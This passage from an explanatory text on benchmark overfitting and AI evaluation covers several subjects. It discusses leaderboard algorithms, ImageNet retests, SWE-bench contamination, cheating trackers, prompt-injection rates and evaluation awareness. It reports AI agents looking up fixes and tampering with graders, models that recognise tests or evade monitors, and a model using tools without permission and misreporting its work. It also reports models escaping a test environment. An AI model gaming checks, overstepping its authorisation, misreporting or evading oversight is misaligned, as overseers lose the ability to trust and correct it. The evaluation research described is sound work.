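Blum and Hardt's remedy is simpler because a leaderboard only has to be accurate about the best entry so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best.

Suppose the best score so far is 70 per cent and the step is one point. If a program scores 70.6, the agent sees 70, so it can't tell whether the program was slightly better or much worse. If a program scores 71.3, the agent sees 71. The published score can rise only about 100 times, however many programs the agent submits, so the agent learns little about the holdout.

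The Ladder's error is at most proportional to the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*, where *k* is the number of submissions. On a leaderboard that publishes precise scores, the majority-vote attack produces an error that grows with √(*k*/*n*). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than √(log *k*/*n*). This limit is lower than the Ladder's bound, so there may be room for improvement.

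In practice, the step is hard to choose in advance, so a second version of the Ladder publishes a score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two entries. This test is lenient. In a single comparison, about one in six equally good entries would pass by chance, but each lucky pass makes the next one harder.

Blum and Hardt ran the majority-vote attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels. The ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real entries in a photo-quality competition, and the ranking barely changed. There had been little overfitting in that competition, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm.

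The protection weakens if one participant has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the holdout must then grow in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that runs 50 agents in parallel should therefore make them share one Ladder.

The booking agent keeps only improvements, a rule that resembles a Ladder with a step of zero. The company could raise the step above zero and hide the exact scores.

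### Rebuilding ImageNet

By the late 2010s, there was good reason to expect that the problem this theory describes had occurred. Researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for each. They drew images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and tested models spanning a decade of research.

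| Test | Model | Original score (%) | New score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 |
| ImageNet | Best on the original test | 82.9 | 72.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best on the original test | 98.4 | 95.5 |

Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test than on the original and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each extra point on the original test corresponded to 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. If researchers had mainly been fitting the quirks of the old images, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

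Recht and colleagues divide the fall in accuracy into three parts: chance, adaptation to the old test, and a difference between the old and new images. Chance accounts for about one percentage point either way on 10,000 images. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, so the researchers think adaptation is an unlikely explanation and attribute the fall mainly to the difference in images. They can't rule out that adaptation lowered every model's score by about the same amount.

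Small differences in how people chose the images had large effects. Recht and colleagues asked at least ten workers whether each candidate image showed a given object, and recorded the share who agreed that it did. They then built three versions of the new ImageNet test.

| Average share of workers who selected the image | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 |
| 85% | −3.2 |
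| 93% | +2.1 |

All three versions contain correctly labelled images from the same source, but scores on them differ by 14 points. That gap is as wide as the range of scores among all the neural networks tested, excluding AlexNet and similar models.

This does not fully explain the fall. Workers selected the original images 71 per cent of the time, so the first version should have been about as easy as the original test. One possible reason is regressional Goodhart. With only about ten workers per image, some of the new images probably reached their target selection rate by luck and were harder than they appeared.

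### Why the rankings survived

A harder test can lower every score without changing the order. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, which they don't claim is the true explanation. Each classifier has a skill *s*, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier's accuracy is then

Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*.

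Suppose σ is 1 and two classifiers have skills of 1 and 2. When the average difficulty is 0, they score 76 and 92 per cent. If it rises to 0.5, they score 64 and 86 per cent. The weaker classifier loses 12 points and the stronger one 6 or 7, so their order stays the same and the gap widens, as in the real results.

Giving all the models the same test also makes their ranking more reliable. If two models are each 80 per cent accurate and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores on 1,000 items has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. If one is right and the other wrong on only 5 per cent of the items, the standard error is 0.7 points, because a sample of items that happens to be easy raises both scores by about the same amount.

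*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers make very similar predictions, which lets researchers reuse a test set more times before overfitting to it. Trying 1,000 similar models gives them far fewer than 1,000 independent chances to score well by luck.

### Kaggle competitions

The ImageNet study could not completely separate adaptation from a change in the images. Competitions on the website Kaggle allow a cleaner comparison because Kaggle splits each hidden test set in two, usually at random. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and their final scores on the private part determine the winner.

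Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 entries. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap was within 2 points, and it was about equally likely to favour either part. Five had larger gaps, but one of them had not divided its data randomly and the other four had very small effective test sets. Of those four, one had a public part of 90 items and another used brain recordings from seven people.

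Overfitting was slightly more visible among the entries with the best public scores. In the four most popular accuracy competitions, those entries' public and private scores differed by at most about 1 point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum, but note that a firm recommendation would need broader evidence.

The largest of these competitions had 35,247 entries and 249,344 public items. If competitors had fixed all their entries in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would have limited the error to about half a percentage point. The real competitors did nothing like the majority-vote attack, which could have made a useless entry appear about 58 per cent accurate on a yes/no test of that size.

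Kaggle competitors also had little reason to overfit to the public leaderboard, because the private score decided the prize, and Kaggle limited how often they could submit. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who use a holdout only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best are also less likely to overfit, because they are in effect following the Ladder algorithm. An agent that makes thousands of submissions and keeps whatever raises the visible score has none of these restraints, so the Kaggle results may not apply to it.

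### When the answers are public

Recent tests of coding agents have been less reliable, largely for reasons other than reuse. Language models learn from much of the public internet, which often includes the test questions and their answers, whereas image classifiers of the 2010s typically learned from a fixed training set that excluded the test images.

SWE-bench Verified, the source of the tasks in METR's maintainer study, consists of problems that open-source developers have already solved in public. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

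They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests rejected correct solutions that did not use a particular implementation. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description did not mention. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

These 82 faulty problems make up 16 per cent of the 500 in the benchmark. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent.

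OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced details of some original fixes or problem descriptions. Google's model did so when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included a detail from the project's later release notes.

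The two faults make each other worse. When a test accepts only the original developers' solution, a model that has memorised it has an advantage over one that writes an equally good solution of its own. The audit does not show how many points memorisation added to any model's score. The Decoder, an AI news site, notes that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in calling the benchmark contaminated, since contamination can inflate its rivals' scores. But OpenAI's own model had also memorised answers.

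OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it as well. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline with human supervision classed 200 tasks as broken, while human reviewers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

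The best model scored 80.3 per cent, so it failed fewer than 20 per cent of tasks and must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those had tests that were too lax, which reviewers considered the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks. The model may have guessed, remembered or looked up the answers to others.

### Looking up the answer

An agent with access to files or the internet may find answers during the test that it never saw in training. The AI company Poolside noticed this when one of its models, partway through training, gained about 20 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend. The model's score of roughly 64 per cent would have put it first on the leaderboard.

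*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) explains that the team became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no similar jump. The project files that came with each task still contained the record of later changes, including the fix the agent was supposed to write, and the model had learned to look there.

Removing that record did not solve the problem, because agents also searched for published solutions online. Blocking the internet would have made some tasks impossible, and searching for information is part of a programmer's job. Telling the model not to copy solutions reduced the behaviour but did not stop it. Some agents go further and attack the grader.

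The best way to measure the effect is to repeat the test with the model unable to look up the answers. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes such a study by Cursor, which sells a coding tool. An auditing agent concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63 per cent of its successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro. When Cursor hid later changes to the code and restricted internet access, the model's score dropped sharply.

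The second result is more informative than the first, because a model that looks up an answer might have been able to work it out on its own. But the tasks were the same and had been public all along, so even the lower score may include answers the model remembered from training.

### Choosing which score to publish

Chatbot Arena uses prompts written by its visitors instead of a fixed set of questions. Visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into a rating. Even though the questions keep changing, a company can still test many models and publish only the best result.

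*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several model variants in private, with Meta, Google and Amazon among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of comparisons.

Luck probably explains only part of a gain that large. The best of ten normally distributed scores exceeds the average by 1.54 standard deviations, so the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the gain. With a few thousand votes for each variant, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of less than 10 points. The rest of the spread would reflect real differences in how much the Arena's voters like each variant. However, *The Leaderboard Illusion* also ran experiments on the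 real site and found that submitting several variants can help even when the underlying models are identical.

A company can remove the luck by collecting new votes for the winner alone. But these votes would not show whether the winner suits anyone other than Arena voters. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

### New cases, later cases and different cases

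People use "unseen data" to mean several things, and the booking company would learn something different from each.

| Check | Example for the cancellation program | What a lower score suggests | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from the same source | Other bookings from the same months, chosen at random | The company overfitted to the old items | Whether the program will work next year |
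| Items dated after training | Bookings made since the program was finished | The program relied on leaked answers, or customers have changed | Which of the two happened |
| A different distribution | Bookings on the new French site | The program relied on something specific to British customers | How it would do in a third country |

The company should split its data randomly at the start and lock part of it away. Recht and colleagues had no such reserve for ImageNet, so they tried to recreate one years later, and models scored more than ten percentage points lower on it than on the original test set.

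Test items created after training are most useful for language models, because a model can't remember an answer that did not exist when it was trained. But newer items may also be harder. Suppose a coding model scores 80 per cent on old problems and 60 per cent on new ones, while an earlier model, trained before either set existed, scores 50 and 45 per cent. The earlier model's 5-point drop suggests that the new problems are harder, but probably not by enough to explain the newer model's 20-point drop, so the newer model may well have remembered some of the old answers. This check stops working once later models train on the new problems, and it fails immediately if the model can find the solutions online.

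Testing on data from a different distribution is the most demanding check. The program may do poorly on a French site even if it has learned British habits correctly, so a poor result there does not show that the company overfitted to its British data. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that changes in distribution may be a more pressing problem than reuse of test sets. If the company plans to open a French site, it therefore needs some French bookings in its tests, however carefully it has protected its British test data.

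## Adversarial evaluation and safety

French bookings would make the company's tests more varied, but the tests would still use only ordinary bookings, which seldom reveal safety faults. *Adversarial evaluation* is a deliberate search for such faults.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose one version of the booking site overcharges the customer by £1 in one session out of 100. Another version exposes a customer's card details in one session out of 100,000, at an average cost of £5,000. The first version passes 99 per cent of random tests and the second passes 99.999 per cent, but the average loss per session is 1p for the first and 5p for the second. The more harmful version has the higher pass rate because a pass rate counts every failure equally.

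Random tests may also miss the serious failure altogether. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* random tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95 per cent upper bound, we look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance. For 10,000 tests,

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/10,000.

At that rate, ten million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. After a large number *n* of tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million such tests. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

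A best guess would differ from the bound and depend on what the team believed before the test. If every failure rate had seemed equally likely, the average estimate after the test would be about one in 10,000, or 1,000 failures in ten million uses. A team with good reason to trust its code would expect fewer.

The calculation also assumes that future sessions are random draws from the same source as the tests. Suppose typing a certain 30-character string into the discount-code box displays another customer's booking. No ordinary customer would type it, so random tests would almost never find the fault. An attacker who discovers the string can use it thousands of times or publish it for others. The company therefore needs to know how hard the string is to find, which random testing does not measure.

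### Searching for failures

A program can search for failures in four steps:

1. Propose some inputs.
2. Run the system on them.
3. Score how close each one came to causing a failure.
4. Produce new inputs that resemble the highest-scoring ones, and repeat.

This is the same kind of optimiser as the overnight agent, except that it tries to make the site fail.

Most of the speed comes from the third step. Suppose the company's chatbot reveals a guest's home address only when a session meets three unrelated conditions, and each holds in one session out of 20. Random testing needs 8,000 sessions on average to find the fault. But if the chatbot's logs show how many conditions a session has met, the search can find one condition, keep it and look for the next, which takes about 60 sessions. If the company can see only whether the address appeared, the search can't tell which failed attempts came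 closer.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, dealt with this lack of partial credit by learning from weaker versions of the system. Their agents controlled a simulated car and a simulated humanoid body. Good agents failed too rarely to guide a search, but less robust versions from earlier in training failed more often. The researchers used those failures to predict which situations would cause trouble for the final agent, and tested it there first. This found failures in minutes or hours instead of days, several orders of magnitude faster than random testing. Random testing sometimes found too few failures even with as much computing as the agent's training had taken. The method depends on the final agent sharing weaknesses with the earlier versions, so it could miss a fault that appeared only late in training.

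In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier judged whether each answer was offensive. This method found tens of thousands of offensive answers. When the first model was only prompted to write questions, nearly 4 per cent of them drew an offensive answer. Training it with reinforcement learning raised the share to about 40 per cent but made the questions repetitive, and many asked what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

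The success rate was therefore a poor proxy for the researchers' goal of getting a broad picture of the chatbot's faults. A hundred versions of one question may reveal only one fault. A search that maximises a classifier's score can also end up finding the classifier's mistakes.

### From failures found to a failure rate

An adversarial search concentrates on bad cases, so the share of its tests that fail does not measure the failure rate in ordinary use. The company can correct for this if it knows how much more often each kind of case appears in its tests than in customers' use.

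In the chatbot example, two of the three conditions hold together in one session out of 400. If the company draws half of its 1,000 tests from those sessions, it should see about 25 failures, because the third condition holds in one out of 20 of them. These sessions appear in the tests 200 times as often as they occur in use, so the company counts each failure as 1/200 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is then 25/(200 × 1,000), or one in 8,000, which is correct. A random sample of 1,000 sessions would probably have contained no failures.

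Uesato and colleagues used this kind of weighting to estimate failure rates without bias. But the company must still test every kind of session that can fail. If it never tests business accounts, for example, weighting the results won't reveal a fault that affects only those accounts.

Another approach is to extrapolate from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each question is to produce an unwanted answer, without waiting for the answer to appear. A developer can often calculate this likelihood from the model's output probabilities, even when it is one in a million. The researchers found that the highest likelihood in a batch of questions rises predictably with the size of the batch.

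Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one in 10,000 chance of making the chatbot reveal an address, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance. If the trend continues, the riskiest of 100,000 questions will have a one in ten chance. The company could make this forecast without having seen a leak. Jones and colleagues' forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. The extrapolation assumes that later questions come from the same source as the tested ones, so it is less informative about an attacker who writes questions unlike any in the sample.

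### Attacking the measure

All of these searches are for faults in the system. Engineers can also search for faults in the measure, by looking for worthless work that gets a high score. The repair depends on where the fault is, so engineers fix the chatbot if it reveals an address but fix the tests if an empty change to the site passes them all.

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked eight well-known benchmarks for AI agents in this way. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's agent solved no tasks but scored 100 per cent on five of the benchmarks, roughly 100 per cent on a sixth, about 98 per cent on GAIA and 73 per cent on OSWorld.

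The researchers attribute the results mainly to the benchmarks not separating the agent's work from the grading well enough. An agent should not be able to reach anything that determines its score. For the booking company, this means running the agent and the tests on separate machines, and accepting only the changed code from the agent. The company can also check the scoring by submitting a change that does nothing. If the change is credited with an improvement, the scoring has a fault.

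The audit shows that an agent could get a top score by cheating, not that the models on the leaderboards did. There is other evidence that models cheat when they can. Buntz notes that in 2025 METR found older models such as OpenAI's o3 tampering with graders, and that they did so in every run on certain tasks where they could see the scoring program. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity tests in which all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried shortcuts or took actions the rules prohibited.

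One way to measure cheating is to set tasks that nobody can complete honestly. For example, an agent might be instructed to charge £100 when the test passes only if it charges £90. An agent that passes must have ignored the instructions or tampered with the test. The American standards agency NIST describes a study in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

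### Two trackers of cheating

Two organisations now publish cheating rates for leading models, and their figures differ. One is the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit whose CheatBench records how often models take shortcuts, such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work (IT Brew, *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*).

The Frontier Hazard Tracker comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting weaknesses in an objective or its evaluation criteria to get a good result without completing the intended task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's rates from 25 scenarios.

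| Model | CheatBench | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Grok | 78% | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |
| Gemini | 75% | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

IT Brew does not say which Grok and Gemini versions CheatBench tested, so only the figures for Claude Opus 5.5 clearly describe the same model.

The definitions may explain part of the difference. An agent that finds the answer key and submits a correct answer has taken a shortcut but has arguably completed the task, so CheatBench might count it when Gray Swan would not.

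The difficulty of the tasks also affects how often a model cheats. Suppose a model cheats whenever it is stuck and can see a shortcut, and shortcuts are visible in half of all tasks. If it gets stuck on 8 per cent of the tasks in one benchmark and 22 per cent in another, it will cheat on 4 per cent of the first and 11 per cent of the second, even though it is equally willing to cheat in both. Instructions can also change the rate. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that telling a model to do its own work sometimes keeps cheating under control.

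Chance might also contribute, because there are only 25 scenarios. The lowest rate iAfrica reports is 0.8 per cent, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. That is less than one scenario out of 25, so Gray Swan presumably ran each scenario several times or averaged partial scores. More runs make the average for these scenarios more precise, but they reveal little about other scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the rest would score 4 per cent, and adding another scenario of the same kind to the test would nearly double its rate.

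Gray Swan's tracker and CheatBench may disagree more about OpenAI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the top seven places on the tracker. On CheatBench, the second most honest model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39 per cent of the time. CheatBench aims to cover the major models, which suggests that it includes OpenAI's. If so, they must have cheated at least that often. Explaining any difference would require testing the same model versions on both sets of tasks.

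For the booking company, these rates are mainly useful for comparing models within one tracker. Neither rate predicts how often an agent will cheat on the company's own tests, which may be easier or harder to exploit.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

Attack success rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker is allowed. One common attack on AI agents is *prompt injection*, which hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, a hotel owner might post a review containing a hidden instruction to recommend his hotel, and a chatbot that reads the review might obey it.

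OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model, says that the model resisted 99.79 per cent of such attacks in an internal test, up from 96.23 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 98 per cent chance of getting past the predecessor at least once, and a 19 per cent chance of getting past the new model. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of getting past the new model rises to 88 per cent, so a persistent attacker would still probably succeed.

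The average would also be the same if one scenario in about 480 failed every time and the others never did, but then repeating an attack would make no difference. To tell the two patterns apart, testers have to attempt each scenario repeatedly.

OpenAI does this for *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful help that it would normally refuse. In one evaluation, automated attackers can read the model's answers and adjust their approach over several turns. If the attackers get *n* attempts, the model passes only if it resists all *n*. OpenAI reports the pass rate for different values of *n*, which is more informative than a single average.

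Gray Swan's prompt-injection test allows attackers 15 attempts. They succeeded at least once in 15 attempts 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attempts were independent, the success rate per attack would be about 0.16 per cent for Gemini and 17 per cent for Nemotron. A developer could then accurately describe Nemotron either as resisting 83 per cent of attacks or as falling to 94 per cent of attackers.

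### Fixing only the attacks already found

If a search finds 30 strings that expose other customers' bookings and the engineers block them, running the same search again may find nothing. That would show only that the old attacks no longer work, and a string that differs by one character might still succeed.

Comparisons between models can mislead for a similar reason. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks consists of prompts that attacking models wrote to beat earlier OpenAI models. The earlier models refuse these prompts less often, which OpenAI says is expected, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much safer the new model is. A fair comparison would give the attackers equal time to search for weaknesses in each model.

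OpenAI partly addresses this by taking half of the fixed prompts from an attacker that had generated no training data, so the model could not have learned that attacker's particular methods. The attackers in the multi-turn test were also held out of training and, according to OpenAI, were quite different from those used in it. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, which is stronger evidence of a general improvement. But other attackers may use approaches that none of OpenAI's attackers tried.

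The company can check how thorough its search is by planting faults. Suppose one engineer secretly adds 20 faults to a copy of the site, and the search finds 15 of them and six real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the search catches about three-quarters of them, so there are probably about eight real faults, of which two are still undiscovered. The real ones may well be harder to find, because an engineer can plant only faults she can imagine.

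### Models that recognise a test

A language model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. If it recognises a share *a* of tests, behaves perfectly in those and otherwise fails at its normal rate *f*, the test will measure a failure rate of

*f*(1 − *a*).

Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. By this formula, the true failure rate would be about 1.7 times the measured one, which is a modest error for most purposes.

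The formula assumes that whether a model recognises a test is unrelated to whether it would fail it, which may be wrong. A request to help with a routine refund looks much the same in a test as in real use, but an unguarded database with a note saying that nobody is watching may look like a trap. If the model recognises every test of its most dangerous behaviour, the measured rate for that behaviour is zero whatever the true rate.

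Researchers often estimate evaluation awareness by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Forkast reports that Apollo found references to a possible evaluation in 16 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them without writing that down. The second possibility is a concern for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI found that it controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

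Tests built from real work should be harder for models to recognise as tests. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this drop could come from misbehaviour that the monitors missed, because OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to try. However, OpenAI's other evaluations also found GPT-6 Astra less likely to break safety restrictions.

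OpenAI later expanded this part of the card to say that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### Successful attacks and harm

The number of successful attacks is also a proxy for harm. An attacker may get a model to write something that looks dangerous but does not work. They may also collect several answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together, none of which counts as a success. OpenAI tries to reduce the first problem by asking whether an answer could meaningfully help someone cause harm, but a grader still has to make that judgement.

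OpenAI's jailbreak tests exclude the additional safeguards that protect the public product, so an attack that succeeds in the test might fail in practice. Testing the model this way makes sense for finding weaknesses in the model itself, but the results overstate the risk to the public from the complete product.

A model can also resist every attack by refusing every request. OpenAI therefore measures how often its models refuse harmless requests as well as how they respond to harmful ones, and reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both. Agents that carry out long tasks face a related conflict, which affected one of OpenAI's releases.

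### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It fell short in staying within its scope and authorisation, and in how it told users what work it had done. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the model used external tools and services without asking permission and was not honest with testers about what it had and hadn't done.

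Saachi Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness, meaning the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Suppose the booking company's agent needs a password that nobody has given it. One agent stops and asks, while another finds the password in a colleague's files and finishes the job. A benchmark that counts completed tasks gives the second agent a higher score. OpenAI in effect treated scope and honesty as guardrails.

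This decision was stricter than OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to release GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. But OpenAI was also under much more pressure to be cautious, because over the summer its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face. It is therefore hard to know how much the test results would have mattered without that added pressure.

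Engadget reports that OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, investigate the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. The company had also paused training of its most capable systems. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says that training resumed only after OpenAI had cut off the models' internet access. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after the decision.

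The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a stricter process. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Teams of its strongest models continually try to escape from the training environment, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. These attempts test the containment as well as the models, which seems sensible after tests caused harm that summer.

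*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it showed more signs of recognising evaluations and was better at evading monitoring in some tests. OpenAI also found that the model was less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. Mowshowitz, a critic of the company's safety work, argues that similar scores amount to losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

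GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the faults that got GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, though GPT-6.2 Astra may still be better than GPT-6.1 Astra in this respect. Saachi Jain's statement, as quoted by CBS News, gave no figure for the bar, so outsiders cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or whether GPT-6.2 Astra had to meet the same bar.

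## Limiting optimisation and keeping some measures out of it

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after training it. Developers can act earlier by limiting how hard they optimise, which makes such faults less likely, and by keeping some measures out of training, so that they can use those measures to detect the faults that remain.

### Stopping early

The simplest limit is to stop optimising while progress towards the goal is still being made. The stopping point is hard to identify because the score keeps rising after that progress starts to reverse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses geometry to find a safe one.

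Suppose the booking company has three page layouts, and its agent decides what share of visitors sees each. The goal is speed plus satisfaction, but the score counts satisfaction at only half its value.

| Layout | Speed | Satisfaction | Goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed | 6 | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| Bare | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10.5 |

Every possible mix of layouts is a point in a triangle, with one layout at each corner. The score rises steadily in one direction across the triangle, so it is highest at a corner, here the bare layout. If the score counted satisfaction at 60 per cent of its value, the detailed layout would have the highest score, 10.8 to 10.6. A small change to the score can therefore move its best option from one corner to another, which here changes the goal by 3 points.

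The goal rises before it falls because the agent's early changes mostly replace the old layout, which helps both the score and the goal. The agent starts by showing each layout to a third of visitors, which gives a goal value of 8.3, and then always changes the mix in the direction that raises the score fastest. By the time nobody sees the old layout, 49 per cent of visitors see the detailed one and 51 per cent the bare one, and the goal has reached 12.5. After that, the agent can raise the score only by moving visitors from the detailed layout to the bare one, which lowers the goal to 11.

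The stopping rule depends on θ, the angle between the directions in which the score and the goal rise fastest. If the agent moves at an angle φ to the score's direction, it may be moving at an angle of up to φ + θ to the goal's. The goal can fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which happens when cos φ is less than sin θ. The agent can calculate cos φ without access to the goal, because cos φ is the score's rate of increase per unit of distance divided by the maximum possible rate. The agent should stop when this fraction drops below sin θ.

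In the example, θ is about 14 degrees and sin θ is 0.24. Along the edge, the score rises at 4 per cent of its fastest rate, so the agent stops with the goal at 12.5.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated problems, such as finding a path across a grid. Without the rule, performance on the real goal rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments. The rule prevented all of these falls, but using it meant losing between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type of problem. The rule is pessimistic because it stops optimisation as soon as performance on any goal within the angle θ might start to fall, even if performance on the real goal would have kept improving.

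The researchers had written both the goal and the score, so they could calculate the angle. A company would have to estimate it from a gold measure, and if the true angle is larger than the estimate, the guarantee no longer holds. It may be simpler for the company to track the gold measure, or a substitute such as the self-internalisation gap, and stop optimising when it peaks.

### Choosing at random from the top candidates

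Another way to limit optimisation is to select less strictly. A *quantiliser* picks at random from, say, the top 10 per cent of candidates instead of choosing the highest-scoring one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, announced this proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor in *New paper* (2015). She was concerned about scores that leave out something people care about. For example, a program that maximises stock-market profits might cause a crash because its score does not account for crashes.

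Suppose the company lists 10,000 changes of the kind its engineers ordinarily make. Their true values and the errors in their scores are standard normal, as in the earlier example of page designs. One of the 10,000 is a disaster that happens to have the highest score.

| Rule | Average true value of the other changes chosen | Chance of choosing the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any change at random | 0 | 0.01% |
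| Pick at random from the top 10% | 1.24 | 0.1% |
| Pick at random from the top 1% | 1.88 | 1% |
| Pick the highest score | 2.72 (if there were no disaster) | 100% |

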